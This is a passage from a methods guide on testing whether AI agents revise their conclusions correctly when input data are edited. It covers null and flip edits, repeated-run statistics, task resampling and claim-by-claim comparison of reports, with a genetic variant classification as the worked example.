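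Answers vary between runs because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that what a model would have answered to an edited input is therefore also a distribution. The tester can estimate that distribution by running the edited input many times.

### How much identical runs differ

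In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. The share of tasks a set-up solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Results on single tasks were much less predictable than these totals suggest. One set-up solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but in five attempts it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. Five runs would therefore give a mixture of successes and failures on about 37% of tasks.

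Setting the temperature to zero, which tells the model always to pick the likeliest token, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still differ between runs. In one pair of zero-temperature runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The two runs searched different parts of the code, and only one fixed the bug. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under study. The tester should use the settings the agent will have in real use.

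### Three comparisons

Repeated runs on the original, null and flip versions allow three comparisons:

| Comparison | What can make the answers differ | Result on Zhang and Li's single-cell questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original and original | chance | 2% differed |
| Original and null edit | chance, or a reaction to any change in the input | 2% differed |
| Original and flip edit | chance, a reaction to any change, or the new evidence | 61% moved to the newly supported answer |

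To find the effect of the flip, the tester subtracts the null rate from the flip's rate. The tester doesn't subtract chance separately, because the null rate already includes it. On these questions, at least 59 of the 61 points are due to the new evidence.

The baseline is not always so low. On the synthetic genetics problems, two runs on identical files agreed only 47% of the time. Zhang and Li also found that Opus 5.5 matched itself in every pair of repeats, but in only 58% of pairs after a null edit that shuffled the lines of each file. Some of this gap could be luck, since there were only four problems with three runs each. Still, a tester who had only repeated the original would have concluded that Opus's answers were stable.

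### Swapping a patient's gender

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that the results of an edit can be misleading without the null comparison. They took 919 short patient descriptions from a medical exam, chosen so that the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the gender and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase result, the 14.9% would look like evidence of bias. A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

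The researchers matched each paraphrase to the gender swap by the share of tokens changed, because bigger edits change more answers. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of a model's answers, and those that altered 60% changed 14%. In the G1 test, switching to the other rare variant is therefore a better baseline than renaming the sample, because it replaces the same entry in the file as the flip.

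Repeated runs alone would not have been a sufficient control here either. In a related experiment on gender and writing style, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 did not significantly exceed the effect of paraphrasing. Comparing against paraphrases can detect a real effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. But the comparison can miss a small effect, because a paraphrase may shift the meaning slightly and so raise the baseline.

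The kind of null edit matters as well as its size. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared two kinds of null edit, both meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, in agents that solve maths problems and answer questions from documents. Rewordings replaced words that carry the meaning with paraphrases or synonyms. Presentation edits reordered sentences, altered the format or added an irrelevant sentence. Among edits matched for size, rewordings changed the agents' answers 19.7 percentage points more often than presentation edits did.

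That figure is probably too high as a general estimate. The gap fell to 11.1 points without the Qwen models, and it was only about one point on a new model held out for checking. When a second model rejudged a sample of the decisions, it agreed only moderately with the first judge and found a gap in the same direction in just 20 of 36 settings. Zhang and Guo also report no repeated runs on unedited questions, so readers can't tell how much of either rate is due to chance, although chance variation should affect both kinds of edit and largely cancel out of the gap. The safest course is to use a null edit of the same kind as the flip, rewording a sentence if the flip is made in text and changing values if it is made in data.

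### Agents with a favourite answer

High agreement can also come from an agent that ignores its input. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, points out that a model which picks one option 93% of the time, whatever the question, will agree with itself in about 87% of pairs. To correct for this, Huynh subtracts the agreement that the model's overall preferences would produce and calls the remainder "excess". If the model picks option k with overall frequency q_k, then

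excess = observed agreement − Σ q_k²

A preference for certain letters cannot explain the 98% agreement on the single-cell questions. The correct answers were A five times, B six times, C five times and D twice. An agent that picked letters at random with those frequencies would agree with itself only 28% of the time, 70 points below the observed rate.

But excess shows only that the answer depends on the question. An agent can have a high excess without opening the data if it recognises each question and recalls the published answer. Huynh found a similar problem in a game where a model hints at a hidden pair of objects by choosing from a fixed menu. Across seven small models, each scored in three ways, excess was positive in all 21 results, but in eight the hints were not measurably more useful than random choices.

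An agent that favours one answer can also look responsive. For example, an agent that calls every variant benign will seem to react when a rare variant is changed to a common one. Subtracting how often the agent says "benign" on the original file corrects for this. Making the opposite change, from common to rare, also exposes the agent, because it still says "benign".

### How many runs are enough

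Suppose the agent keeps "likely pathogenic" in all ten runs on the common variant. It is tempting to conclude that it never follows this edit. If its true rate of following is p and the runs are independent, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The agent could therefore still follow the edit up to about 26% of the time (a one-sided 95% bound). The bound for a single question is 63% with three runs, the number used in most of Zhang and Li's experiments, and about 10% with 30 runs. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 responses per prompt to measure how prompt edits change a model's behaviour.

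Comparing two rates takes more. Suppose null edits change 14% of answers and the tester wants to detect a flip that changes 30%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.14 and p₂ = 0.30, this is 7.85 × 0.3304 / 0.0256, or about 101 runs after the null edit and another 101 after the flip.

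The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. For Zhang and Li's rates of 2% and 61%, the formula gives about six runs per condition, though it is rough for so few runs. For the gender swap's rates of 14.9% and 14.1%, it gives about 30,000 per condition. A paired design like the one Yang and colleagues used may need fewer, but 919 cases cannot show that the two rates are equal.

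### Runs on one task are not evidence about others

These calculations assume independent observations. A hundred runs on the G1 file can measure very precisely how the agent treats that file, but they provide almost no information about how it would treat another gene. In the experiment by Zhang and Li, the Claude agents followed the flip in every run on five of the 18 questions and in no run on two others. A tester who had chosen only one of those seven questions would have reported a rate of 100% or 0%.

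When runs on the same task resemble each other, each repeat adds less information than a new task. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on 80% of the problems. If ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task and R is the number of runs per task, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor of

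1 + (R − 1)ρ

The median ρ was 0.74, which gives a factor of about 4 for five runs. At that correlation, 20 tasks with five runs each provide about as much information as 25 independent runs, rather than 100. The chance of detecting the difference between 14% and 30% would fall from about 80% to under 30%.

The tester can allow for this by resampling tasks instead of runs:

1. For each task, calculate the share of runs that changed after the flip and subtract the share that changed after the null edit.
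2. Draw tasks at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original list. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

All runs on a task have to stay together in the draw, across every version and model. Taking the difference within each task also removes some noise, because after any edit, some tasks are more prone to changed answers than others. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does paired and grouped calculations like this.

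The correction is large. If Opus 5.5's 54 flip runs were independent, the 95% interval for its rate of following flips would be about 46% to 72%. Zhang and Li resampled tasks instead and got 39% to 80%, roughly what 22 independent runs would give. Even this interval may be slightly too narrow, because the 18 questions came from only 13 studies and questions from the same study can share data. Miller recommends treating such related questions as one group, and found that doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test.

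Resampling by task estimates how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind. If the tester cares only about a fixed set of tasks, such as the ten analyses that a laboratory runs every week, the differences between tasks are not a source of error, so the interval can be narrower. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new tasks and twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set.

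### Dividing a fixed budget

With N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the average is

(B + W/R) / N

where B is the variance between tasks and W is the average variance between runs on the same task. More runs reduce only W/R, while more tasks reduce everything. If new tasks cost nothing, it is best to run each one once. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this for software tasks that a program can generate in any number.

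Verified edits are not free. If preparing a task costs c_p and a round of runs costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of rounds is

R* = √(W c_p / (B c_g))

Suppose a tester has $5,000. Preparing a task with its null and flip versions takes $150 of a specialist's time, and one round, with a run on each of the three versions, costs $6. Zhou and colleagues' median for W/B was 0.34, which gives R* = √(0.34 × 25) ≈ 2.9. The choices then look like this:

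| Rounds per task | Tasks the budget covers | Width of the interval, compared with three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4% wider |
| 3 | 29 | – |
| 10 | 23 | 8% wider |
| 30 | 15 | 33% wider |

Any number of rounds from one to ten gives nearly the same precision, but measuring how much identical runs differ requires at least two. Agents may also vary more from run to run than models that write short programs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 agent configurations five times each, and differences between repeated runs accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores. If W/B were 2, the best number of rounds in this example would rise to seven.

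A sensible plan is to start with a pilot of three rounds on about ten varied tasks and use it to estimate W and B. If the runs on each task mostly agree, the remaining runs should go to new tasks, with two or three rounds each. If they often disagree, five to ten rounds per task are worthwhile. When no new tasks are available, the tester can put the extra runs where the pilot results were most mixed, as *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes. The tester should then decide before the main runs how to weight the pilot and the later results. But if a single analysis matters in its own right, such as the G1 report for a laboratory that will use the agent on that gene every day, 30 runs on each version of that one file are more useful than three runs on ten other genes.

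## Compare claims instead of wording

After the runs, the tester has several reports on the original file and several on each edited version, all worded differently. The tester needs to compare what the reports claim, because changing one word can reverse a conclusion, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the conclusion the same.

Comparing claims is a method from fact-checking. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which breaks a long text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that a trusted source supports (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, *TriQua*, 2026). To test whether an edit to the input changed an agent's conclusions, the tester breaks the reports from the original and edited inputs into atomic facts and compares the two sets.

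### The algorithm

1. Split both reports into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. "It is likely pathogenic" becomes "c.703G>A is likely pathogenic".
3. In the report on the edited file, put the old detail back wherever the agent copied the new one. The claim becomes "c.412C>T is likely pathogenic".
4. Match claims on the same subject, including those that disagree.
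5. Label each pair as the same, contradicted, numerically changed, more certain or less certain. An old claim with no partner is dropped, and a new one with no partner is added.
6. Check the labels against the expected-change list. If a claim had to change, also check its new value.

Step 3 is necessary because step 2 puts the variant's name into almost every claim. Without step 3, claims 2 to 8 would differ from the originals in any report that used the new name, so an agent that only pasted "c.703G>A" into the old text would seem to have made all seven required changes.

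The restored sentences are only for comparison and may well be false, so step 6 uses the values the agent wrote. The tester should restore only the copied name and leave anything the agent worked out, such as "block 235", unchanged. If the edited detail is a short number, replacing it everywhere could alter unrelated figures, so the tester should replace it only where it describes the edited item.

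The matching rule in step 4 must be able to pair claims that contradict each other. *PaperTrail* (2026), which links a model's answers to scientific papers, pairs only claims that make the same assertion. Under that rule, "likely pathogenic" and "benign" would not match, and the tester would see one dropped claim and one added claim instead of a reversal. A better definition of a contradicted pair, from *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), is two sentences that concern the same specific fact and cannot both be true.

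### The count for the benign variant

Switching to the common variant should change seven claims: the variant's name and the six claims that depend on it. The table compares the original report with two possible new reports in which the tester has put the old name back.

| Claim in the original report | Shallow report | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| 2. The variant is c.412C>T | same | same |
| 3. c.412C>T cuts the protein short at block 138 | same | contradicted: swaps one block at 235 |
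| 4. None of 120,400 gene copies has c.412C>T | same | numerically changed: 8% of copies |
| 5. c.412C>T meets PVS1 and PM2 | same | PVS1 and PM2 dropped, BA1 added |
| 6. c.412C>T is likely pathogenic | same | contradicted: benign |
| 7. The laboratory should confirm c.412C>T and seek more evidence | same | contradicted: no follow-up |
| 8. Testing relatives for c.412C>T is worthwhile | same | contradicted: no reason to test |

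Claims 1, 9 and 10 are the same in all three reports. Claim 2 looks unchanged even in the correct report because step 3 restores the original name, so the tester has to check the name separately before that step. Counting the name, the shallow report has one of the seven required changes and the correct report has all seven. Without the name, the shallow report has none of the other six and the correct report has all of them.

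Claim 5 gets three labels but counts once, because the tester counts entries on the expected-change list, not the claims the software extracted. The number of extracted claims depends heavily on the software. Liu and colleagues tested one tool that extracted 5,198 claims from 200 long answers and another that extracted 10,686 from the same answers.

The list should also indicate whether a report may leave a claim out. If the new report never mentions follow-up, it drops claim 7, and a tester could read that as "none" or as an omission.

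### Changed to what?

A claim can change and still be wrong. Suppose another agent looks up the common variant's protein effect and frequency correctly but overlooks the BA1 rule. It lists no criteria, classifies the variant as "of uncertain significance", recommends only a search for more evidence, and advises relatives to wait. All six dependent claims have changed, but only the protein effect and the frequency are right.

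Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, use the distinction between claims and wording in a test of two models that answer questions about medical images. They took the reasoning a model had written about an image, changed one clinical detail and gave the edited reasoning back to the model. Another model had already stated the answer each edit implied, which is the answer a reader would give from the edited reasoning alone. The tested model could then give the implied answer, keep its old one or switch to something else. Only giving the implied answer counted as following the edit.

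In their experiment, the distinction hardly affected the results. When the edited reasoning was returned to the model labelled as evidence, LLaVA-Med changed its answer in 36.3% of cases and gave the implied answer in 33.3%. For MedGemma, both figures were 55.9%. Nearly all of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model that changed its answer usually had only one alternative.

A variant has five possible classes, so an agent that abandoned "likely pathogenic" and picked one of the other four at random would be right only 25% of the time. It would still always pass a test that only checks whether the answer changed. A frequency could change to a practically unlimited number of wrong values. The study's criterion is therefore more useful than its rates, especially because the study edited a model's reasoning and not its input files.

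Bhowal and Mahanta also excluded cases in which the model had already given the implied answer before the edit. The same exclusion makes sense here because an agent that already calls the original variant benign cannot show that it follows a change to "benign". The tester should report such runs separately.

### Three results to report

Let M be the claims that must change and K the claims that must stay the same. For each claim i, let oᵢ be its value in the original report, nᵢ its value in the new report and eᵢ the value on the expected-change list, all with the old name put back. The tester should report:

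- required changes made: the share of claims in M with nᵢ ≠ oᵢ
- required changes made correctly: the share of claims in M with nᵢ = eᵢ
- unwanted changes: the number of claims in K with nᵢ ≠ oᵢ

Here are the results for four reports on the common variant. Suppose the "uncertain" report, which overlooks BA1, also misstates the sequencing coverage.

| Report | Required changes made | Made correctly | Unwanted changes |
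|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Only the variant's name changes | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| "Uncertain" report | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 |
| Correct report | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |

The first two rows are identical, so copying the new name earns nothing.

Combining all this into one score, such as the share of all claims that are right, can hide a failure to update dependent claims. For the shallow report, that share is 4 of 10 after the switch to the common variant, because only the sample, the variant's name, the coverage and the reference genome are correct. It is 8 of 10 after the switch to the other rare variant and 10 of 10 after the renaming. Over the three edits the agent scores 22 out of 30, or 73%, although it never updated a dependent claim. Adding 90 correct claims about laboratory methods and other matters that the variant does not affect would raise the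 shallow report's score on the common variant from 40% to 94%.

Giving equal weight to changes and non-changes does not solve the problem. An agent that never changes a claim has a success rate of 0 on the claims that must change and 1 on those that must stay, which averages 0.5. An agent that changes every claim gets 1 and 0, which also averages 0.5. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score that treats the two rates symmetrically can separate a judge model that never changes its verdict from one that always does, and the same arithmetic applies to agents.

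An average over different kinds of claim can mislead in a similar way. In the medical image study, LLaVA-Med followed 42% of edits about whether a finding was present but only 3% of edits that swapped left and right. The overall figure of 33% doesn't show this weakness, which matters because confusing left with right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. The study had only 29 left-right edits, but MedGemma also did worst on that kind.

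### How well models extract claims

A person can split a ten-claim report in a few minutes. For hundreds of runs, the tester will want a model to do it.

*Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to the algorithm above. It extracts claims from two Wikipedia biographies of the same woman, one in English and one in another language, then pairs the claims and labels how they relate. It has no equivalent of step 3, because nobody edited the biographies.

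Researchers tested five methods of extracting claims, all running on GPT-5.1, on 600 sentences that people had split into claims by hand. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of extracted claims that match a human's with the share of the human's claims that the method found. A method adapted from FActScore scored 54%, and the best method, adapted from a 2025 system called Claimify, scored 74%. When only exact matches counted, the FActScore method fell to 32% and the Claimify method to 71%.

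Invented claims probably don't account for most of the shortfall, even at 74%. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found only one that misrepresented its source. Another 13 (3.2%) were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. Models seem to copy content reliably and differ from people mainly in where they divide a sentence and what they leave out.

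Leaving out context can change a claim's meaning. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Splitting the sentence into very short claims may lose the year or the exclusion, while keeping it as one claim means marking the whole claim wrong if only the year is wrong. They instead store a core statement and attach its conditions as separate items. In the genetic report, BA1 depends on both the core statement, "8% of gene copies carry the variant", and its condition, "in one continental population".

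Sometimes the model has to infer the missing context. Claimify, introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "Testing relatives [for c.412C>T] is worthwhile". The brackets show a reviewer which words to check, since the model might insert the wrong variant's name.

### How well models label pairs

Labelling the pairs is a form of entailment checking. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A standard entailment model classifies whether statement A entails statement B, contradicts it or does neither. The tester has to run the check in both directions to establish that two claims mean the same thing. For example, "the variant is on 8% of gene copies" entails "the variant is common", but a variant can be common without being on exactly 8% of copies.

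Song and colleagues asked models for finer labels, which also distinguish a claim that adds detail from one that repeats another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 93% accuracy over six labels, and GPT-5.1 did no better. GPT-5.1 had written most of the test pairs by altering a known claim, and people had then checked them, so the pairs were tidy. Models will probably make more errors on real reports.

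If errors are independent, 93% accuracy per pair gives about a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of labelling all ten pairs in a report correctly. A person should therefore read at least the pairs that decide the result, six or seven per report in the genetic example.

Similarity scores make it easy to find pairs of claims on the same subject in step 4, but they don't show whether the claims agree. In the biography study, contradicted claims had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, while unrelated ones averaged 0.359. Song and colleagues kept up to five candidates above 0.7 for each claim and used the labelling model to decide whether they agreed.

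### Typical errors

**Numbers.** Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, changed numbers in true claims to make them false and asked models to check the claims against the evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro caught 86 to 93% of ordinary changes, such as a different value or a range that excluded the true one, but only 39% when the change was a minus sign. That weakness would be serious in the problem about the strength of a DNA loop, where swapping patients and controls should change only the sign. The model's overall rate was 74%, partly because it caught only 17% of cases in which symbols hid the digits. An agent's report is unlikely to contain hidden digits.

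The opposite error is to treat a number the agent has only rounded as a changed claim. In *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of true claims as written, but 61% when the number was rounded and 44% when it was replaced by a range that contained it. GPT-5's rates varied much less, at 76%, 75% and 73%.

Ordinary code is safer for comparing numbers. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) first converts values to a common format, so that "8%" and "0.08" match, and then counts them as different only if the gap exceeds a tolerance chosen for the task. Values on opposite sides of a threshold should not count as equal, even if the gap is within the tolerance. For example, frequencies of 4.9% and 5.1% are close, but BA1 applies only to the second.

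**Negation.** "The variant does not cut the protein short at block 138" could mean that the protein is intact or that the cut is somewhere else. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), people and a model judge agreed on 77% of 240 examples when deciding whether a "not" or "never" applied to a whole statement or only part of it. When a negated claim is ambiguous, it is best to check what the report says happened instead, such as "one block swapped at 235".

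Chen and colleagues asked seven model judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after about 95% of edits that preserved a claim's meaning, they changed it after 32% of edits that altered the meaning. They detected edits that made a claim cover more cases 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it more certain, for example by removing "may". The judges graded each version separately, so a model that sees both side by side may do better.

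The extraction step can also lose a hedge before any claims are compared. *CREDENCE* (2026) instructs its model to keep words like "may" and reporting verbs like "suspected" when it splits a sentence. Keeping these words may not be enough, because entailment models often treat an accusation or an expectation as a fact, according to *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026). If a correct report mentions that "the referring doctor suspected a pathogenic variant", such a model might conclude that the report still gives the old classification. In genetics, going from "likely pathogenic" to "pathogenic" is a change of class under the rules, so labeling it "more certain" would be wrong.

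*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models tend to accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them. "The variant is common and likely pathogenic" might therefore pass as an updated claim because the first half is new and correct, even if the evidence doesn't support the second. Splitting the statement into two claims allows the second half to be checked separately.

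But splitting claims can reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues also tested short claims for which the evidence was already at hand, and checking the whole claim at once was slightly more accurate than splitting it first (an F1 of 86.2% against 85.9% with one model, and 87.6% against 83.5% with another). When a claim was split, wrongly rejecting one part was enough to reject the whole claim. It is best not to split a sentence that makes only one assertion.

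If the software fails to match "likely pathogenic" with the same conclusion in different words, it will report one claim dropped and another added, as if the agent had changed its conclusion. *ProofDiff* (2026), which compares mathematical proofs, partly guards against this by checking that its model has classified every pair exactly once and requesting a full replacement if it has not. This check catches skipped pairs but not incorrect matches.

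Models are also poor at noticing missing information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with a single flaw. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs when the flaw was content that had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when the flaw was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%.

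Listing the facts first and then looking for each one helped. On single notes, the best of the eight designs flagged 8% of those with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.5% of intact ones. Checking fact by fact flagged 25% of the notes with a missing fact and only 2.7% of the intact ones. That still misses three omissions in four, but the tester may do better, because the genetic report contains far fewer facts than a consultation and the tester already has the list. The tester should ask about each listed claim in turn, and never just ask a model whether anything is missing.

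Fox and colleagues also found that 32% of the facts in their intact notes appeared in more than one place. An agent might likewise write "benign" in the body of its report and leave "likely pathogenic" in the summary. Step 4 should collect every statement on a subject and count the change as made only if they all agree.

### Turk's judge and the human reviewers

The cancer-record study shows how much can go wrong when a model grades a whole set of recommendations at once. For the 100 pairs that the three medical professionals rescored, Turk also measured the agreement between the scoring model and their majority with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

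κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The observed agreement was 69% and kappa was 0.46, which implies a chance agreement of about 43%. The reviewers' kappas with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.72, so the model was near the bottom of the human range.

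Agreement depended strongly on the type of edit:

| Edit | Kappa, model and human majority | Model's mean score | Human mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a biomarker result | 0.67 | – | – |
| Add or remove past surgery | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Delete biomarker results | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The averages are close even where kappa is almost zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the model gives 0 where the reviewers give 0.5 as often as it gives 0.5 where they give 0, the two averages are identical. For the surgery edits, the low kappa may also make the disagreement look worse than it is. Most of those scores were 0, so chance agreement was high and a few disagreements were enough to make kappa low.

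Turk therefore recommends reading the scores as results about groups of cases. They can support a statement like "models rarely update their advice after a surgery edit", but they can't show whether a model updated its advice for a particular patient. Even the averages depend on the judge. When Claude Opus scored everything, five models' averages fell by 4 to 7 percentage points, although the ranking stayed the same.

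Narrower questions should be easier to grade reliably. "Does the new report still recommend trastuzumab?" leaves less to judgement than "Did the recommendations update correctly?" Before relying on a grader, the tester can write a shallow report and a correct one by hand and confirm that the shallow one scores 0 of 6 and the correct one 6 of 6. The tester can also compare two reports on the same file, since any differences come from chance variation or the comparison itself. A person should then label a sample of real pairs, with enough claims of each kind to calculate an error rate for each.

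### Asking the agent to fill in a form

Most of these difficulties disappear if the agent returns its results in fixed fields, such as "frequency", "criteria" and "classification", because a script can then compare the fields directly, without extracting or matching claims. This works best when the tester knows the dependent steps beforehand and each has a short answer from a fixed set, as in the genetic report.

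Having to answer in a set form may make some models less accurate. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to answer reasoning questions in formats such as JSON, a common way to label data fields. Six open-weight models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, while three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost none. But *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports a loss of 36 points for Haiku 4.5 under a JSON schema, and none for the larger Sonnet 4.6. The studies differed in their tasks and prompts, so a tester can't assume that a model that did well in one of them will stay accurate in a new test.

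The bigger drawback for this kind of test is that the form guides the agent's work. A field called "population frequency" prompts the agent to look up the frequency, which it might not have done otherwise. The agent may then pass the test but still write shallow reports in normal use. A form also leaves out hedges and reasons, and it can hide conflicts between its fields and the text a doctor will read.

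A good compromise is to let the agent write its usual report and have a separate model transfer the contents to the form. Lee and colleagues found that writing first and formatting afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. The second model should see only the report, because if it also saw the patient's file or the expected answers, it could fill in a value the agent never gave. Each field also needs a "not stated" option so the model doesn't have to guess.

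## Decide whether an unchanged conclusion is justified

Comparing the claims will often show that the conclusion stayed the same. That can be correct, since an agent shouldn't revise its conclusion after every edit. Justified invariance means that a conclusion stays the same because the edited input still supports it. The tester therefore has to establish both that the edited input supports the conclusion and that the agent kept it for that reason, not because it reused an old report or remembered the answer.

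### Good reasons for a conclusion to survive

| Reason | Example from the genetic report |
|---|---|
| The edited detail is irrelevant | A new sample name has no bearing on the classification |
| The value stays on the same side of a threshold | The frequency falls from 8% to 6%, still above the 5% that BA1 requires |
| Other evidence is enough | The common variant is benign on frequency alone, so a different effect on the protein changes nothing |
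| Different inputs share an answer | c.412C>T and c.655C>T both cut the protein short early, and the population table has no copies of either |
| The edited data are less credible than what they contradict | A new table has the original variant on 2 of 25 gene copies (8%), but a much larger one has it on none of 120,400 |

Distrust of the data is a special case, discussed separately below, because the edited input no longer supports the conclusion if taken at face value.

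Switching from c.412C>T to the other rare variant, c.655C>T, changes details that matter but leaves "likely pathogenic" correct. An agent shows justified invariance if it redoes the analysis, reports the new protein effect and frequency, and keeps the classification. An agent that just pastes the new name into its old report also gives the right classification, but its invariance isn't justified because it hasn't redone the analysis, and its report still has the old variant's "block 138" and "0 of 120,400".

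### Right answers from wrong values

The pasted report's success is an example of what software testers call coincidental correctness, in which a program runs faulty code and still produces the right output. *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) describes two ways this can happen. The faulty code may produce no wrong value on that input, or it may produce one that later steps cancel out. Testers call the second case failed error propagation. In the pasted report, "block 138" is a wrong value, but PVS1 applies to a cut at either block, so the error does not affect the classification.

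How easily a step hides an error depends on how much information it discards. Clark and Hierons (2011), in *Squeeziness*, measure this using entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify a value. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Squeeziness is the entropy of a function's input minus the entropy of its output:

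Sq = H(I) − H(O)

Suppose a step has eight equally likely inputs, and four lead to each of two outputs. Then H(I) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits and H(O) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the step loses 2 bits. If the tester replaces the input with one of the other seven at random, the output has a 3/7 chance (about 43%) of staying the same, even though the step works correctly.

More generally, if there are d equally likely inputs and mᵢ of them lead to output i, a random swap leaves the output unchanged with probability

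Σ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) / (d(d − 1))

An uneven split raises the probability that a random input swap leaves the output unchanged. If seven of the eight inputs lead to one output and one leads to the other, the step loses about 2.5 bits of information, and 75% of random swaps leave the output unchanged.

Real classifications may well be uneven. Suppose the reference folder covers 1,000 equally likely variants, with 800 of uncertain significance and 50 in each of the other four classes. Classifying a variant then discards almost 9 of the 10 bits that identify it, and a perfect agent would give the same class after 65% of random swaps. A tester who swapped variants at random and expected the conclusion to change each time would fail that agent about two times in three.

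Squeeziness is only a rough guide to this probability. The two were closely correlated (above 0.96) in simulations by Clark and Hierons, but they can rank functions differently. A function that sends three of its five inputs to one output and two to another loses 1.35 bits, while one that sends three of its four inputs to one output and the fourth to another loses 1.19. Yet randomly swapping one input for another leaves the output unchanged 40% of the time in the first function and 50% in the second. Patel and colleagues normalise squeeziness by dividing the loss by H(I), which gives 0.58 and 0.59 and at least puts these two functions in the right order.

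### How often errors disappear in programs

In *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation* (2014), Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues ran more than 7 million test cases on 30 programs. On average, failed error propagation affected one test in ten. Two of their five measures of information loss had a rank correlation of nearly 0.95 with how often it happened. Patel and colleagues used the normalised squeeziness of the whole program, which is easier to compute, and found a correlation of about 0.77 in 18 C programs.

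Jahangirova and colleagues list rates from earlier studies that range from 7.4% to 78%, though some of these include runs in which no wrong value ever arose. Their own rate for tests of a whole system was 11.4%, but the 60 affected runs came from only 4 of the 22 faults they triggered, and 41 of those runs came from a single fault.

In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) examined the same collection of real Java faults, using the tests that come with it. For every test that failed, about 38 others passed despite a wrong internal value. This seems to conflict with the results of Jahangirova and colleagues, who found no such cases when they tested single functions. Errors probably need to pass through more code than a single function before they disappear. Abou Assi and colleagues found the effect more often in tests that run large parts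 of a program, and in two further programs every error that disappeared did so after leaving the faulty function. Some of the 38 may also have passed because the test did not check the wrong value, as often happened in the runs that Du and colleagues studied.

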